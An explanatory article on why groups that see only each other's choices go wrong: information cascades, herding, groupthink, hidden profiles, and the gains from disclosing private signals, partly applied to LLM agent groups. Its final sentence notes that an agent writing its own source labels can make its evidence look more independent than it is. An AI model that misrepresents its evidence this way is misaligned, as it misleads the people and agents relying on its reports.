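# Requiring agents to disclose their private signals as a remedy for collective error

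## Why do groups that see only each other's choices go wrong?

A group can settle on a wrong answer even when its members together hold enough evidence for the right one. This can happen without any member being foolish or biased, as long as they see only each other's choices or conclusions and not the evidence behind them. One proposed remedy is *forced disclosure*, a rule or mechanism that passes each member's private evidence to the whole group, whether or not the member would have volunteered it.

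Economists have studied this error since the early 1990s, mostly in people who act in turn and watch each other. Social psychologists had already found a similar error in committees, whose members talk at length but leave out the facts that would have changed the decision. Computer scientists have recently taken up the question too. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) applies the economists' theory to groups of large language models (the programs behind AI chatbots) that use one another's decisions as inputs. In *Interacting Large Language Model Agents* (2024), the models share their decisions with each other but keep their observations private.

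### The basic terms

Suppose every house on a street needs a new roof, and the households decide one after another whether to hire a newcomer or the old firm, which is better than a bad newcomer but worse than a good one. The *state* is the unknown fact they are all trying to get right, which is whether the newcomer does sound work. Nobody will find out until the first hard winter. Each household has telephoned a different former customer of his, and what that customer said is the household's *private signal*, meaning evidence about the state that only one agent has observed. (An agent is any person or program that makes a decision.) The *action* is hiring or refusing the newcomer, which the neighbours can see from the name on the scaffolding. The *public belief* is the probability that the newcomer is good, given only what everyone can see.

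### The binary model

In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) modelled this kind of situation simply enough to solve by hand. The state has two possible values, initially equally likely. Agents act once each, in a fixed order. Each agent receives one signal, favourable or unfavourable, which is correct with probability p. This probability is above one half and the same for every agent, and the signals are independent given the state. Each agent sees all earlier actions but no earlier signals. Agents gain only from choosing correctly, so they have no reason to conform for its own sake. An agent who is indifferent between the two options tosses a coin.

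Let p be 0.7, and suppose that the newcomer is in fact good.

The first household has only its own telephone call with a customer to go on. It hires him if the report is favourable and refuses if it is unfavourable, so anyone who sees whether scaffolding goes up can work out what the customer said.

If the first household hires, the second infers that it heard a favourable report. If the second has also heard a favourable report, it hires too. If its own report was unfavourable, the two equally strong signals cancel, the odds return to even, and it tosses a coin. The first household hires if its signal is right, which has probability 0.7, and the second then follows with probability 0.7 + 0.3/2 = 0.85. Both therefore hire with probability 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595, or in general p(p+1)/2. By the same reasoning, both refuse with probability 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195, or (1−p)(2−p)/2. In the remaining 21%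 of cases, one hires and the other refuses.

The third household has seen two hirings and has itself heard an unfavourable report. It cannot tell whether the second household heard a favourable report or hired on a coin toss. If the newcomer is good, the chance of two hirings followed by an unfavourable report is 0.595 × 0.3 = 0.1785. If he is bad, it is 0.195 × 0.7 = 0.1365. The probability that he is good is therefore 0.1785/0.315, or about 57%, so the household hires him despite the unfavourable report. It would also have hired him after a favourable one, so anyone who sees its scaffolding learns nothing about what it heard on the telephone.

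The fourth household knows that the third scaffold reveals nothing about the third household's signal, so it ignores that scaffold and is left with the same public evidence the third household had. The same is true of every later household. This is an *information cascade*, in which each agent does best to act on the public belief whatever its own signal is, so its action reveals nothing new. The stranger's estimate stays at 75.3% after the second scaffold, even if two thousand are built.

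If the first two households chose differently, their signals must have been opposite. The two signals cancel, so the third household is in the same position as the first, and the process starts again. Ohio State University's *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Exchange as Informational Cascades*, a set of lecture notes on the model, compares this to deuce in tennis, where play goes on until one side leads by two. In an endless line of households, a cascade eventually starts, and the chance that it is the wrong one is 0.195/(0.595 + 0.195), or 24.7%.

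Cascades also begin early. With p at 0.7, the chance that no cascade has begun is 4.4% after four agents and below 1% after six, and on average about two and a half agents act before one begins. The first two agents are each right 70% of the time (the second gains nothing on average from watching the first), the third and fourth 74.2%, and the fifth and sixth 75.1%. No later agent exceeds 75.3%. If a thousand households each make a telephone call and then choose in turn, the last is only about five percentage points more likely to choose correctly than if it had relied on its own call alone.

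The chance of a wrong cascade depends on the quality of the signals and on whether an indifferent agent flips a coin or follows its own signal. The survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the agent follows its own signal. The second action then always reveals the second signal, and the chance of a wrong cascade falls to (1−p)²/(p² + (1−p)²), where p is the probability that a signal is correct.

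| Chance that one signal is right | Error of an agent acting alone | Wrong cascade, coin toss at ties | Wrong cascade, own signal at ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 40% | 36.8% | 30.8% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 24.7% | 15.5% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 14.3% | 5.9% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 6.0% | 1.2% |

The 24.7% figure applies to only one convention and should be quoted with it. Under either convention, the error stops falling after a handful of agents, however long the line. The 1992 paper also proves that, under mild conditions, the probability that a cascade has started approaches one as the line grows, for any finite number of signal values and not just two. If actions stayed informative for long enough, the public belief would become nearly certain and would outweigh any single signal of limited strength. The problem is that a much less certain belief is already enough to outweigh such a signal.

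### Sensible agents, bad outcome

For the sake of its own roof, the third household was better off following its neighbours, which is right 57% of the time, than trusting its own telephone call, which is right 43% of the time. But if it had refused to follow them, everybody further along would have learned that one more customer was unhappy. The household would have borne all the added risk of choosing wrongly, while the benefit went to people it may never speak to.

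*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992), which reached the idea independently in the same year, calls this the "herd externality" and gives a more extreme example than the roofs. A hundred people choose in turn between restaurants A and B. Before anyone receives a signal, A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Ninety-nine people then receive signals in favour of B, but the one person whose signal favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person's signal cancels the first's, so they also choose A because of its slight initial advantage. They would have chosen A whatever their signal, so the third person learns nothing from their choice, and everyone else follows. All hundred eat at A, although their combined signals make it practically certain that B is better. If the second person had followed their own signal, the third would have chosen B, and so would everyone after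 them.

The formal model in the same paper instead has a continuous range of options, only one of which pays. Each agent has a signal with probability α, and the signal is true with probability β; otherwise it is pure noise. The probability that nobody finds the paying option, however many people try, is (1−α)(1−β)/(1−α(1−β)). If half the agents have signals and half the signals are true, this probability is one in three. If people chose without watching each other, someone in a large enough group would almost certainly find it.

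Banerjee concludes that a large population can do better if the first few agents are not allowed to see each other's choices. Those agents then have to use their own signals, and later agents can learn from their choices. This is a real alternative to disclosure, but it benefits later agents by withholding information that would have helped the early ones.

Cascades also rest on very few households' signals, though somebody counting scaffolds might think that a thousand households have endorsed the newcomer. A single piece of public evidence slightly weaker than one telephone call can therefore make the next household follow its own report again. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect of extra signals occasionally becoming public by chance. With p at 0.75, the thousandth agent finds a correct cascade under way 81% of the time if no such signal ever appears, 86% if one appears per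 thousand agents on average, and 98% if ten do. They warn that a noisy announcement before the first decision can leave some agents worse off, because it makes the early actions less informative. Once a cascade has begun, actions are already uninformative, so everyone welcomes more public evidence.

This cascade depends on each household having only two options, to hire or refuse. An unfavourable report that lowers a household's confidence from 75% to 57% doesn't change its choice, so the neighbours can't detect the report. If each household had to post its exact probability on the gate, and did so honestly, the neighbours could work out its signal and no cascade would form. Banerjee argues more generally that herding becomes harmful when choices are not "sufficient statistics" for the information behind them, meaning that others cannot recover from a choice everything in the evidence that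 bears on the state. Even a continuous range of options doesn't guarantee that they can, as the restaurant paper shows. An agent in that model gains nothing from being nearly right, so small differences in evidence do not produce small differences in action.

### Herding and groupthink

*Herding* is the broader term. It covers any case in which agents take the same action after seeing others take it, whether or not there is a cascade. The two differ once signals vary in strength, though some economists treat the words as synonyms. If a very strong signal is always possible, an agent deep in a long run of hirings might still refuse, so its decision to hire is still weak evidence about what it had heard. *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* (Smith and Sørensen, 1996) showed that in a more general setting herds must arise while cascades might never do so, and that a herd can be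 wrong only if there is a limit to how strong a private signal can be. Agreement alone is also poor evidence of error. If everyone on a street could read everyone else's telephone notes, all the households would end up making the same correct choice.

*Groupthink* has a different cause, the wish for agreement in a close-knit group. The psychologist Irving Janis, in his book *Groupthink*, used the word for what happens when that wish overrides a realistic appraisal of the alternatives. Here it means premature agreement in a group whose members hold back doubts or contrary evidence. The main case is the decision of President Kennedy's advisers to back the Bay of Pigs landing, the failed invasion of Cuba by exiles. One adviser, Arthur Schlesinger, objected strongly in a memorandum to the President and the Secretary of State but said little in the meetings. The President's brother took him aside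 and told him not to press his objections any further. At the most important meeting, the President asked members one by one for their vote but did not call on Schlesinger. The Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, kept from the group the objections of three officials outside it.

Janis lists eight symptoms of groupthink. Four concern how a group judges itself and its opponents: a sense of invulnerability, shared rationalisations, belief in its own morality, and stereotypes of the enemy. The other four can keep evidence that someone holds from reaching the rest of the group: pressure on doubters, self-censorship, an illusion of unanimity, and members who act as "mindguards" by shielding the leader from unwelcome news.

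Groupthink has fared badly as a complete theory. Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, a review of the evidence, describes an experiment by Won-Woo Park that tested 23 of the theory's predictions. Two were supported, and seven relationships were significant in the opposite direction. In some studies, close-knit groups showed less self-censorship, although the theory considers them most at risk. Aldag accepts the use of the word to mean only too much deference to agreement, provided that examples of it are not taken as support for the whole theory. The argument for disclosure requires only this narrower meaning.

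Schlesinger still thought that the plan was bad. The third household on the street has changed its mind, and for a good reason. A secret ballot would have recorded Schlesinger's opposition, whereas the household, asked in private after seeing two scaffolds, would give the same answer that it gives in public. (Not every victim of groupthink is a silent Schlesinger: Janis thought that members often suppress their doubts without noticing, and a ballot would do less for them.)

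### Evidence that nobody mentions

A committee can also fail without any pressure or order of speaking. Suppose three people have to buy one of two used vans, and every fact about the vans matters equally. All three know two good things about van B: it has low mileage and a new clutch. Van A has three good points, but each member knows only one, and each knows a different one. The first has seen a full service record, the second knows that the chassis is free of rust, and the third has persuaded the seller to include a year's warranty. Each member counts two points for B and one for A, so B wins the vote three to nil, even though together they knew of three points for A and two for B.

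In a *hidden profile*, the evidence that everyone shares favours a wrong option, while the pooled private evidence favours the right one. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) introduced the design with an example in which seven facts support A and four support B, but each of three members knows all four facts for B and only three for A. This is not a cascade, because the members can go wrong without seeing each other's choices. Reading out the votes wouldn't help, since three votes for B would only confirm what each member already thought.

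Discussion often fails to help, and Stasser and Titus give a reason that is mostly arithmetic. Suppose each van buyer has a one-half probability of mentioning each fact they know. The low mileage, which all three know, then comes up 87.5% of the time, while the service record, which only one knows, comes up half the time. A member switches to A only after hearing both of the others' private facts, so a majority for A forms only if all three private facts come up, which happens one time in eight. The real odds are probably worse, because people tend to argue for whatever they currently prefer, and all three started out preferring B. The student groups in the 1985 experiment likewise tended to choose the candidate that most members had favoured beforehand.

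### What disclosure would have to repair

Forced disclosure requires both the households on the street and the members of the committee to report what they observed as well as what they concluded. In 1992, Bikhchandani and colleagues compared a line of agents who see earlier actions with a line who see earlier signals. Given the same signals in the same order, the two lines behave identically until a cascade begins. After that, the agents who see only actions keep repeating the same choice. When signals are visible, a household may still hire despite its own unfavourable report, but later households see that report, and a long enough run of such reports leads them to stop hiring. With enough independent signals, later agents become almost certain of the true state.

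But the street and the committee go wrong for different reasons. On the street, neighbours see only a name on some scaffolding, so a household's choice cannot convey its signal. Every household might be glad to share its telephone notes but have no means of doing so, in which case a noticeboard might be enough, without any compulsion. The van committee's members can say anything they like to each other, yet nobody mentions the service record. Similarly, Schlesinger put his objections in writing to two of the men in the room, but he did not press them in front of the group. In such groups, the rule has to draw out facts that people are reluctant to raise or do not realise only they know. The member who knows the service record has little reason to think it matters, because that member prefers van B and has no idea that the other two each hold one more point for A.

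## How much does a group gain when private signals are disclosed?

Suppose the street puts up a noticeboard and, before choosing a roofer, every household pins up what its former customer said. The binary model is otherwise unchanged, so each report is still right with probability 0.7. The third household now has three reports, its own and the two on the board. Its best choice is to follow the majority, and it errs only if at least two of the three reports are wrong, which happens 21.6% of the time. When households could see only scaffolding, those far down an endless line still erred 24.7% of the time.

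| Place in the line | Error when earlier choices are visible | Error when earlier reports are visible |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 30% | 30% |
| 3rd | 25.8% | 21.6% |
| 5th | 24.9% | 16.3% |
| 11th | 24.7% | 7.8% |
| 21st | 24.7% | 2.6% |
| 51st | 24.7% | 0.14% |

The middle column assumes coin tosses at ties. Under the other convention, with its 15.5% error, the noticeboard needs seven reports to do better.

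### Adding up the evidence

The majority rule comes from adding up the strength of the reports. A favourable report is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as likely if the newcomer is good as if he is bad. The natural logarithm of that ratio, 0.85, is the report's *log-likelihood ratio*, which measures how strongly a signal favours one state over another. An unfavourable report has a log-likelihood ratio of −0.85. These numbers can be added for independent signals, so the total is positive exactly when favourable reports outnumber unfavourable ones. If some reports are stronger than others, counting them is no longer enough. A report that is right 90% of the time has a log-likelihood ratio of 2.20, which outweighs two ordinary reports against it (1.69) but not three (2.54).

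In a cascade of hirings, the public total stays at 1.12, the value of two scaffolds, and a single unfavourable report cannot bring it below zero. With the noticeboard, if the newcomer is in fact good, the total rises by an average of 0.34 per household and can grow without limit.

The error then falls exponentially with the number of reports, n. A wrong majority requires at least half of the reports to be wrong. Any sequence with that many errors has a probability of at most (0.3 × 0.7)^(n/2), and there are 2^n possible sequences, so the chance of a wrong majority is at most (4 × 0.3 × 0.7)^(n/2) = 0.84^(n/2). This bound is loose for a small group but gives the right long-run rate. Each further pair of reports multiplies the error by about 0.84, so the error halves with roughly every eight reports.

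In their 2021 survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues measure how much of this gain people can get just by watching each other. They calculate what share of the gap between one signal's accuracy and certainty a late agent closes by seeing earlier choices. The share is 18% at p = 0.7, and it approaches one half for very accurate signals and zero for very weak ones. When signals are right 51% of the time, watching the whole line raises accuracy only to 51.3%. Disclosure would eventually close the rest of the gap, but pooling eleven reports of such weak signals still leaves an error rate of 47%, and reducing it to 5% takes about 6,800 reports.

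Households on a street with a noticeboard still end up acting alike, so someone who only counted scaffolds could not tell for a long while whether the street had one. But the noticeboard shows even reports too weak to change a household's choice, so the public belief keeps incorporating new information.

A partial remedy is to let agents choose from a finer scale than yes or no. Bikhchandani and colleagues work out a case in which the state is 0 or 1, each agent picks a number between them, and the penalty is the squared distance from the truth. When signals are right 70% of the time, going from three options to five cuts the typical eventual error from 0.5 to less than 0.2. When signals are right 51% of the time, forty-nine options are no better than three, because the first agent picks a number at or near the middle whatever its signal, and everyone after it does the same.

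### When some signals are very strong

The telephone reports on the street all have the same modest strength. When signals vary in strength, Smith and Sørensen's result depends on whether that strength has an upper limit. Signals are *bounded* if no single signal can push an agent's confidence past some fixed level short of certainty, and *unbounded* if, for every such level, there is some chance of a signal that pushes confidence past it.

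Bikhchandani and colleagues illustrate the difference between bounded and unbounded signals with a signal that is a number s between 0 and 1, where high numbers favour the good state. In their bounded example, s has density 1/2 + s in the good state and 3/2 − s in the bad one, so any number is at most three times as likely in the good state as in the bad one. In the unbounded example, the densities are 2s and 2 − 2s, and their ratio, s/(1 − s), grows without limit as s approaches 1.

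When private signals are bounded, the group cannot become certain from observing choices alone. Once the public log-likelihood ratio exceeds that of the strongest possible signal, everyone follows the public belief and learning stops. In some bounded cases, the public belief approaches that point without reaching it. Each choice then still reveals something, but so little that the group can settle permanently on the wrong option.

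When private signals are unbounded, the public belief cannot settle short of certainty. If it did, each later agent would have some fixed chance of receiving a signal strong enough to make it dissent, and that chance would differ between the two states. Each choice would then be about as informative as the last, and onlookers who saw an endless series of them would become certain.

When signals can be arbitrarily strong, a group can reach the truth without disclosure, though it may take an extraordinarily long time. In *The Speed of Sequential Asymptotic Learning*, Hann-Caruthers, Martynov and Tamuz (2017) calculated the speed for normally distributed (bell-shaped) signals, centred on +1 in one state and −1 in the other. If the t-th agent sees all earlier signals, the public log-likelihood ratio, a measure of the group's confidence, grows in proportion to t. If the agent sees only earlier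 choices, the ratio grows in proportion to the square root of log t, so doubling it requires raising the number of agents to the fourth power. Doubling the confidence reached after a hundred agents therefore takes about a hundred million agents when only choices are visible, compared with two hundred when signals are visible.

When private signals are normally distributed and agents see only earlier choices, the chance that the t-th agent errs falls no faster than about 1/t, and the expected wait until the last mistake is infinite. If agents can see earlier signals, the chance of error falls exponentially. Very strong signals are extremely rare under a normal distribution. When they are more common, the expected wait can be finite even if agents see only choices, and Hann-Caruthers and colleagues show that learning from choices can come arbitrarily close to the speed of learning from signals,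 though it never matches it.

The kind of signal a group has hardly matters in practice. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that no data could distinguish extremely strong but extremely rare signals from signals that do not exist.

### Groups that keep meeting

These agents each act only once. Committees and forecasters meet repeatedly, with new evidence each time, and this does correct a wrong consensus. But Harel, Mossel and colleagues (2014) showed in *Rational Groupthink* that a large group corrects it hardly any faster than a small one.

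In their model the state is fixed. In every period, each of n agents receives a new private signal, chooses an action, and then sees what all the others chose. The signals are independent given the state, and nobody's payoff depends on anyone else's action. The agents update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. They are also *myopic*, meaning that each picks the action that looks best for the current period and ignores what its choice might teach the others.

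Even an agent working alone would eventually find the truth, because its own signals accumulate. Its chance of error after t periods falls roughly as e^(−at), where the rate a depends on the quality of the signals. If n agents publish their signals, each has n times as much evidence, and the error falls as e^(−nat). Harel and colleagues prove that when agents see only each other's actions, the rate cannot exceed a fixed limit, however many agents there are. For normal signals, the limit is 4a. In the long run, four agents who share such signals therefore learn faster than any number who see only each other's actions. A group of n agents who see only actions uses at most 4/n of its evidence.

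For normal signals, their formulas also give a lower ceiling for a group of n agents, 4n/(√n + 1)² times the speed of a lone agent.

| Agents | Long-run speed when watching actions, at most | Long-run speed when sharing signals |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 10 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 3.8 | 1,000 |

The waste arises because the agents respond to one another, which makes their actions correlated even though their signals are independent. Suppose that, by bad luck, all the agents choose wrongly in the first period. In the second, each sees a unanimous group and would need unusually strong private evidence to dissent. None has it, so they continue to agree, and they take this agreement as further evidence for the wrong answer.

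Continued agreement is stronger evidence for the consensus when the other agents would have dissented more readily. If agents dissented only on overwhelming evidence, their agreement would mean little, and they would become readier to dissent. If slight evidence were enough, unbroken agreement would be strong evidence that the consensus is right, and they would become less ready to dissent. The two effects balance when the evidence needed for dissent grows steadily with time. An agent's own evidence also grows steadily, but in a large group it grows only slightly faster than the amount needed, so a wrong consensus can last a long time. Extra members add potential dissenters but make each one more reluctant to dissent, which cancels nearly all the benefit of their signals.

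Harel and colleagues prove that when everyone has been wrong for long enough, each agent's private signals almost certainly point strongly to the right answer. Each agent would be nearly sure of the truth if it had never seen the others. If the agents disclosed their signals, the error would end at once. Unlike the advisers in Janis's account, they are not keeping quiet for the sake of harmony.

The same paper also looks at early periods, since a long-run result could be irrelevant to a committee that meets five times. It considers a group that grows while each member's signals weaken, so that all the signals from one period are together always as informative as a single normally distributed signal that is right 84% of the time. For any fixed number of periods, if the group is large enough, every member almost certainly copies the first period's majority from the second period on. Accuracy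 therefore stays at 84% or below over those periods, whereas sharing signals would raise it to about 98% after four periods.

*Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks* (Huang, Strack and Tamuz, 2021) shows that there is a limit on how fast a group can learn, however patient its agents are, in any network where information can travel from every agent to every other. The limit holds even though patient agents, unlike myopic ones, might sometimes go against the consensus to inform the others or to see how they respond. If signals are right 90% of the time, no group learns more than ten times as fast as one agent alone, so a thousand agents lose at least 99% of their information.

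*The Social Learning Barrier* (Brandl, 2025) goes further by dropping the assumption that agents act in their own interest. Even a planner who dictates everyone's strategy cannot make every member learn faster than a fixed limit. With the street's signals, which are right 70% of the time, that limit is 0.339, compared with 0.087 for an agent alone, so four agents who share their signals (0.349) still exceed it. The difficulty is that to be right nearly always, an agent has to follow a well-founded consensus even when its own signals disagree, but to inform the others, its actions have to reflect those signals.

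A planner can favour some agents at the expense of others. In one of Brandl's examples, half the group always acts on its latest signal and never learns, while the other half watches and learns very fast. The limit also disappears if each state has two equally good actions, because agents can then disclose their signals by encoding them in the choice between the two.

But if agents on a network see only their immediate neighbours' signals, Brandl finds that the ceiling rises only in proportion to the size of the largest neighbourhood, however big the network is.

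People in a laboratory behave much as this theory predicts. In *Learning Through Imitation*, Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (2026) had 606 participants guess over twenty rounds whether an urn held mostly red or mostly green balls. Each round included a new draw, which matched the majority color 60% of the time. Groups of eight did no better than groups of four when participants saw their own draws and the others' guesses, but did better than groups of four when participants also saw everyone else's draws.

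They also found that participants who could see all the draws did better when they could see other people's guesses too. This does not fit the theory of perfect reasoners, because the guesses contain no further information once all the draws are public. Participants relied on the guesses mainly when the numbers of red and green draws were close, apparently letting others do part of the arithmetic. (The sessions with draws alone all ran online, while half of those with draws and guesses ran in a laboratory, but online and laboratory results were very similar in the sessions with both.) For human groups, at least, this is a reason to keep choices public when signals are disclosed.

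### Is better evidence always better?

A group could also try to improve its private signals without disclosing them, so that members still see only each other's past actions. *Value of Information in Social Learning* (Sato and Shimizu, 2026) shows that this can leave some agents worse off, even if anyone deciding alone would prefer the new source of signals, whatever the decision. When agents can see all past signals, the same improvement leaves every agent at least as well off.

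An example from the street uses the same kind of signals as they do. Suppose that hiring a bad newcomer costs four times as much as hiring a good one saves, so a household hires only if it is more than 80% sure that the newcomer is good. Former customers either reveal whether he is good or give a vague answer. With the better source, customers are vague 30% of the time if the newcomer is good and 10% of the time if he is bad. With the worse source, the figures are 50% and 10%.

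The better source helps the first household but harms the second. Under the better source, a vague answer makes the newcomer 75% likely to be good, and the first household refuses him. Its refusal could mean either a vague answer or a damning one, so a second household that also gets a vague answer refuses too. As a result, the second household misses a good newcomer 9% of the time. Under the worse source, a vague answer makes him 83% likely to be good, and the first household hires him, so a refusal can only mean a damning answer. The second household then never misses a good newcomer, and it hires a bad one only if both answers were vague, which happens 1% of the time. Even with a bad hire counted as four times as harmful as missing a good newcomer, the second household's expected loss is less than half what it is under the better source.

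The harm would disappear if the second household could hear what the first was told. Two vague answers from the better source make the newcomer 90% likely to be good, so the second household would hire him and do exactly as well as under the worse source.

Sato and Shimizu find that this problem rarely appears in the simplest models. With two possible signals and two possible actions, an action either fully reveals the signal or reveals nothing, and in nearly every such case better signals leave everyone at least as well off. The binary street example is therefore a poor guide to whether better signals help in general. For agents far down the line, they find that a source does at least as well as any other, for every possible decision, only if its signals are unbounded, which is the condition Smith and Sørensen studied.

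### Errors that everyone shares

Everything so far assumes that the signals are independent given the state. But suppose all the former customers had their roofs done last spring, so none of the roofs has been through a winter. If the newcomer's work fails in frost, every report will be wrong in the same way, and pinning them all to a board will not correct the error.

A standard formula gives the size of the loss. Treat each signal as the truth plus an error, let every error have the same variance, and let r be the correlation between any two of them. The average of n such errors has a variance of (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times that of a single error. The average of m independent errors has a variance of 1/m times that of a single error. Setting the two equal shows that n correlated signals are worth

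n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Ten signals with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 2.7. A hundred are worth 3.3, and no number of them is worth more than 1/r, or 3.33. The formula is exact for normal signals and only a guide for yes-or-no reports. Harel and colleagues credit Clemen and Winkler, in a 1985 paper, with the general point that many correlated signals can contain less information than a few independent ones.

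Disclosure can even do harm here if the group fails to notice the correlation. Households that add up ten log-likelihood ratios as if they were independent get a total 3.7 times too large, so they will be 99% sure when the evidence justifies only 78%.

Correlation between errors can help a group when it is negative. Brandl describes three agents whose signals are each right two-thirds of the time, and in every case exactly two of the three are right. The majority of their pooled signals is therefore never wrong. The correlation between their errors is −0.5, which makes the denominator of the formula zero and the value of the three signals infinite. Ten perfectly correlated signals, by contrast, are only as informative as one, so sharing them gains nothing.

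When a group's errors overlap, the source of the next signal matters more than the number of signals. If the street has ten reports whose errors have a correlation of 0.3, ninety more of the same kind add the equivalent of about half an independent report. Calling one customer whose roof has already survived a winter adds a full independent report, provided that customer's errors are unrelated to the others'.

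## What must agents disclose, and how can a rule require it?

On the street's noticeboard, each household posts what its former customer said. It could instead post its probability that the newcomer does sound work, or a paragraph explaining why it plans to hire him. A disclosure rule has to specify which of the three is required. The probability is the quickest to read, but it sometimes leaves out information the other households need.

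### When a probability is enough

An agent's stated probability can reveal everything that its signal implies about the state, provided that readers know what the agent believed before the signal arrived. If the board already shows two favourable reports, each right 70% of the time, readers put the chance that the newcomer is good at 84.5%. If the third household then posts "70%", it must have heard an unfavourable report, because its probability is below 84.5%. In log odds, its belief is 0.85 and the public belief was 1.69, a difference of about −0.85, which is the value of one unfavourable report. A reader who thought that the household had started from even odds would have taken the same 70% for a favourable report.

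The subtraction works because the customers' reports are independent given the state. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2022) proves a general version for agents who share a prior and take turns announcing their probabilities. In the proof, the value of an agent's private signal is how much it would reduce the uncertainty of an outsider who has heard every announcement so far. Signals that are independent given the state partly duplicate one another, so together they are worth no more than the sum of their separate values. Once each of n agents holds a signal worth at most a tiny amount ε, the group has at most nε left to learn, and its agreement rests on nearly all the evidence. *From Agreement to Asymptotic Learning* (2011) reaches a similar result however the agents came to agree, provided that their probabilities are common knowledge,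 meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

Sharing a number is also better than sharing the evidence when readers could not interpret it. For example, most patients would find a radiologist's estimate of "90%" more useful than the scan.

### Evidence that works only in combination

Suppose Alice and Bob each toss a fair coin in private, and the state is whether the two coins differ. Alice's coin tells her nothing about the state, so she announces 50%, and so does Bob. They agree at once and could keep announcing 50% forever. If Alice says "heads" instead, Bob knows the answer. Kong and Schoenebeck use this example to show a case their result doesn't cover. The coins are independent of each other, but not given the state, because anyone who knows whether they differ can work out one from the other. Evidence in an ordinary office can have the same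 structure. If one clerk knows the date on an invoice and another knows when the supplier went out of business, the two dates together may suggest fraud even though neither does alone.

*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) had already shown that agents who exchange probabilities can agree on a different answer from the one they would reach by sharing their information directly, but that such cases are rare. An online review of the paper explains both points with dice. Two people each roll a fair die, and the state is whether they rolled the same number. Both announce a one-in-six probability of a match, whatever they rolled. If the dice are slightly loaded so that the six faces have six different probabilities between 16.4% and 17.0%, each announcement reveals the roll. For example, only someone who rolled the likeliest face announces 17.0%.

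This escape depends on the players stating their probabilities to a decimal place. If they round to whole percentages, at least four of the six faces produce the same "17%". Few people state their beliefs to a fraction of a percent, and fewer could work backwards from somebody else's number to the observation behind it. The reviewer expects people to fail at that inference and concludes that they need to share their actual observations. A committee can therefore take little reassurance from the rarity result.

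Agreement is also a poor sign that an exchange of probabilities has finished. In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) construct a conversation in which two rational agents take turns announcing a probability. They announce 1/4 four times in a row, then both settle on 3/4. Each repetition rules out some possibilities even though the number stays the same, so ending the exchange at the first agreement would leave them at 1/4.

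A written explanation, or *rationale*, can succeed where a bare number fails, because the agent can mention the coin or the date in it. A rationale is also shorter than a file of documents, and it can reveal a mistake in reasoning that the documents alone would not. But the agent chooses what goes into it. The van buyer who knows about van A's service record prefers van B, and could explain that preference at length without mentioning the record. Handing over the evidence itself leaves less to the agent's judgement, and an agent that can withhold a document may still be unable to forge one.

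### The same evidence counted twice

Suppose three neighbours each tell you they are 70% sure that the newcomer is good. You can't tell from these numbers whether they all spoke to the same customer. If they spoke to three different customers, the odds multiply to 12.7 to 1, or 93%. If they all spoke to the same one, the evidence warrants only 70%.

The dice review has an example of the same difficulty. A coin lands on one side 90% of the time, and nobody knows which side. Somebody flips it twice. Two people each see one of the flips, chosen at random, without knowing which flip the other saw. Both see heads, so each thinks it 90% likely that the coin favours heads. If they saw different flips, the right answer is 99%, and if they saw the same one, it is 90%. By exchanging probabilities they arrive at 94%, which is a sensible compromise but wrong in both cases. They could find the right answer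 if each also said whether they saw the first or second flip, so a disclosure needs to include where the signal came from.

Engineers call it *data incest* when an agent unknowingly counts the same information more than once. Hamdi and Krishnamurthy (2013), in *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks*, give the example of a diner who posts a poor rating of a restaurant. A second diner, influenced by that rating, posts another. The first diner returns to the site, takes the second rating as confirmation of their own, and posts a third. Jain and Krishnamurthy, in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, describe the same loop among language models that work asynchronously. Each model updates the latest belief it has received with a new observation and broadcasts the result. A model can then receive a belief that already includes its own earlier observation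 and count that observation again.

Double counting can reverse a decision. Suppose the first two households on the street hear unfavourable reports and post their probabilities. The third and fourth each read those two numbers and hear a favourable report of their own. With two reports against and one in favour, each posts 30%. The fifth household also hears a favourable report, but it sees only the third's and fourth's numbers. If it treats them as independent, it counts two unfavourable reports against its own favourable one, arrives at 30% and refuses the newcomer. But three of the five reports are favourable, so the right figure is 70% and it should hire him.

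The fifth household could correct the error by adding the third's and fourth's totals and subtracting the first's and second's, since each of the later totals includes both earlier ones. Hamdi and Krishnamurthy derive the weights for this correction in any network, for an administrator who knows who heard from whom. They prove that the correction can be exact only if each agent has a direct link to everyone whose number it has to add or subtract. If the fifth household cannot see the second's total, no choice of weights removes the error completely. A board of labelled customer reports avoids this calculation, because the fifth household can strike out duplicates.

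Labels also raise the question of how much a second report from the same source should count. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) tested this on language models in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, using two sources that each issued three reports. Every report was right 65% of the time, but they varied how correlated the errors in one source's reports were. Three agreeing reports from one source were worth three reports when their errors were independent, 1.70 when the correlation was 0.3, 1.27 when it was 0.6, and one when the reports were copies.

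The prompts gave the source labels and the exact degree of dependence. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol used almost exactly the right weights, while the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 counted three copies as about 2.9 reports. Shao and colleagues then told the models to count only the earliest report from each source. This helped Haiku when the reports were copies but harmed it about as much when they were independent, and it also made Opus and Sol less accurate on independent reports. Real groups seldom know the degree of dependence as a number, so their records must at least show whether an agent copied a source, summarised it or observed something new.

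Who writes the record also matters. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models weigh a message differently depending on its claimed source, even when nothing in the transcript authenticates the claim. An agent that writes its own labels can therefore make its evidence look more independent than it is.

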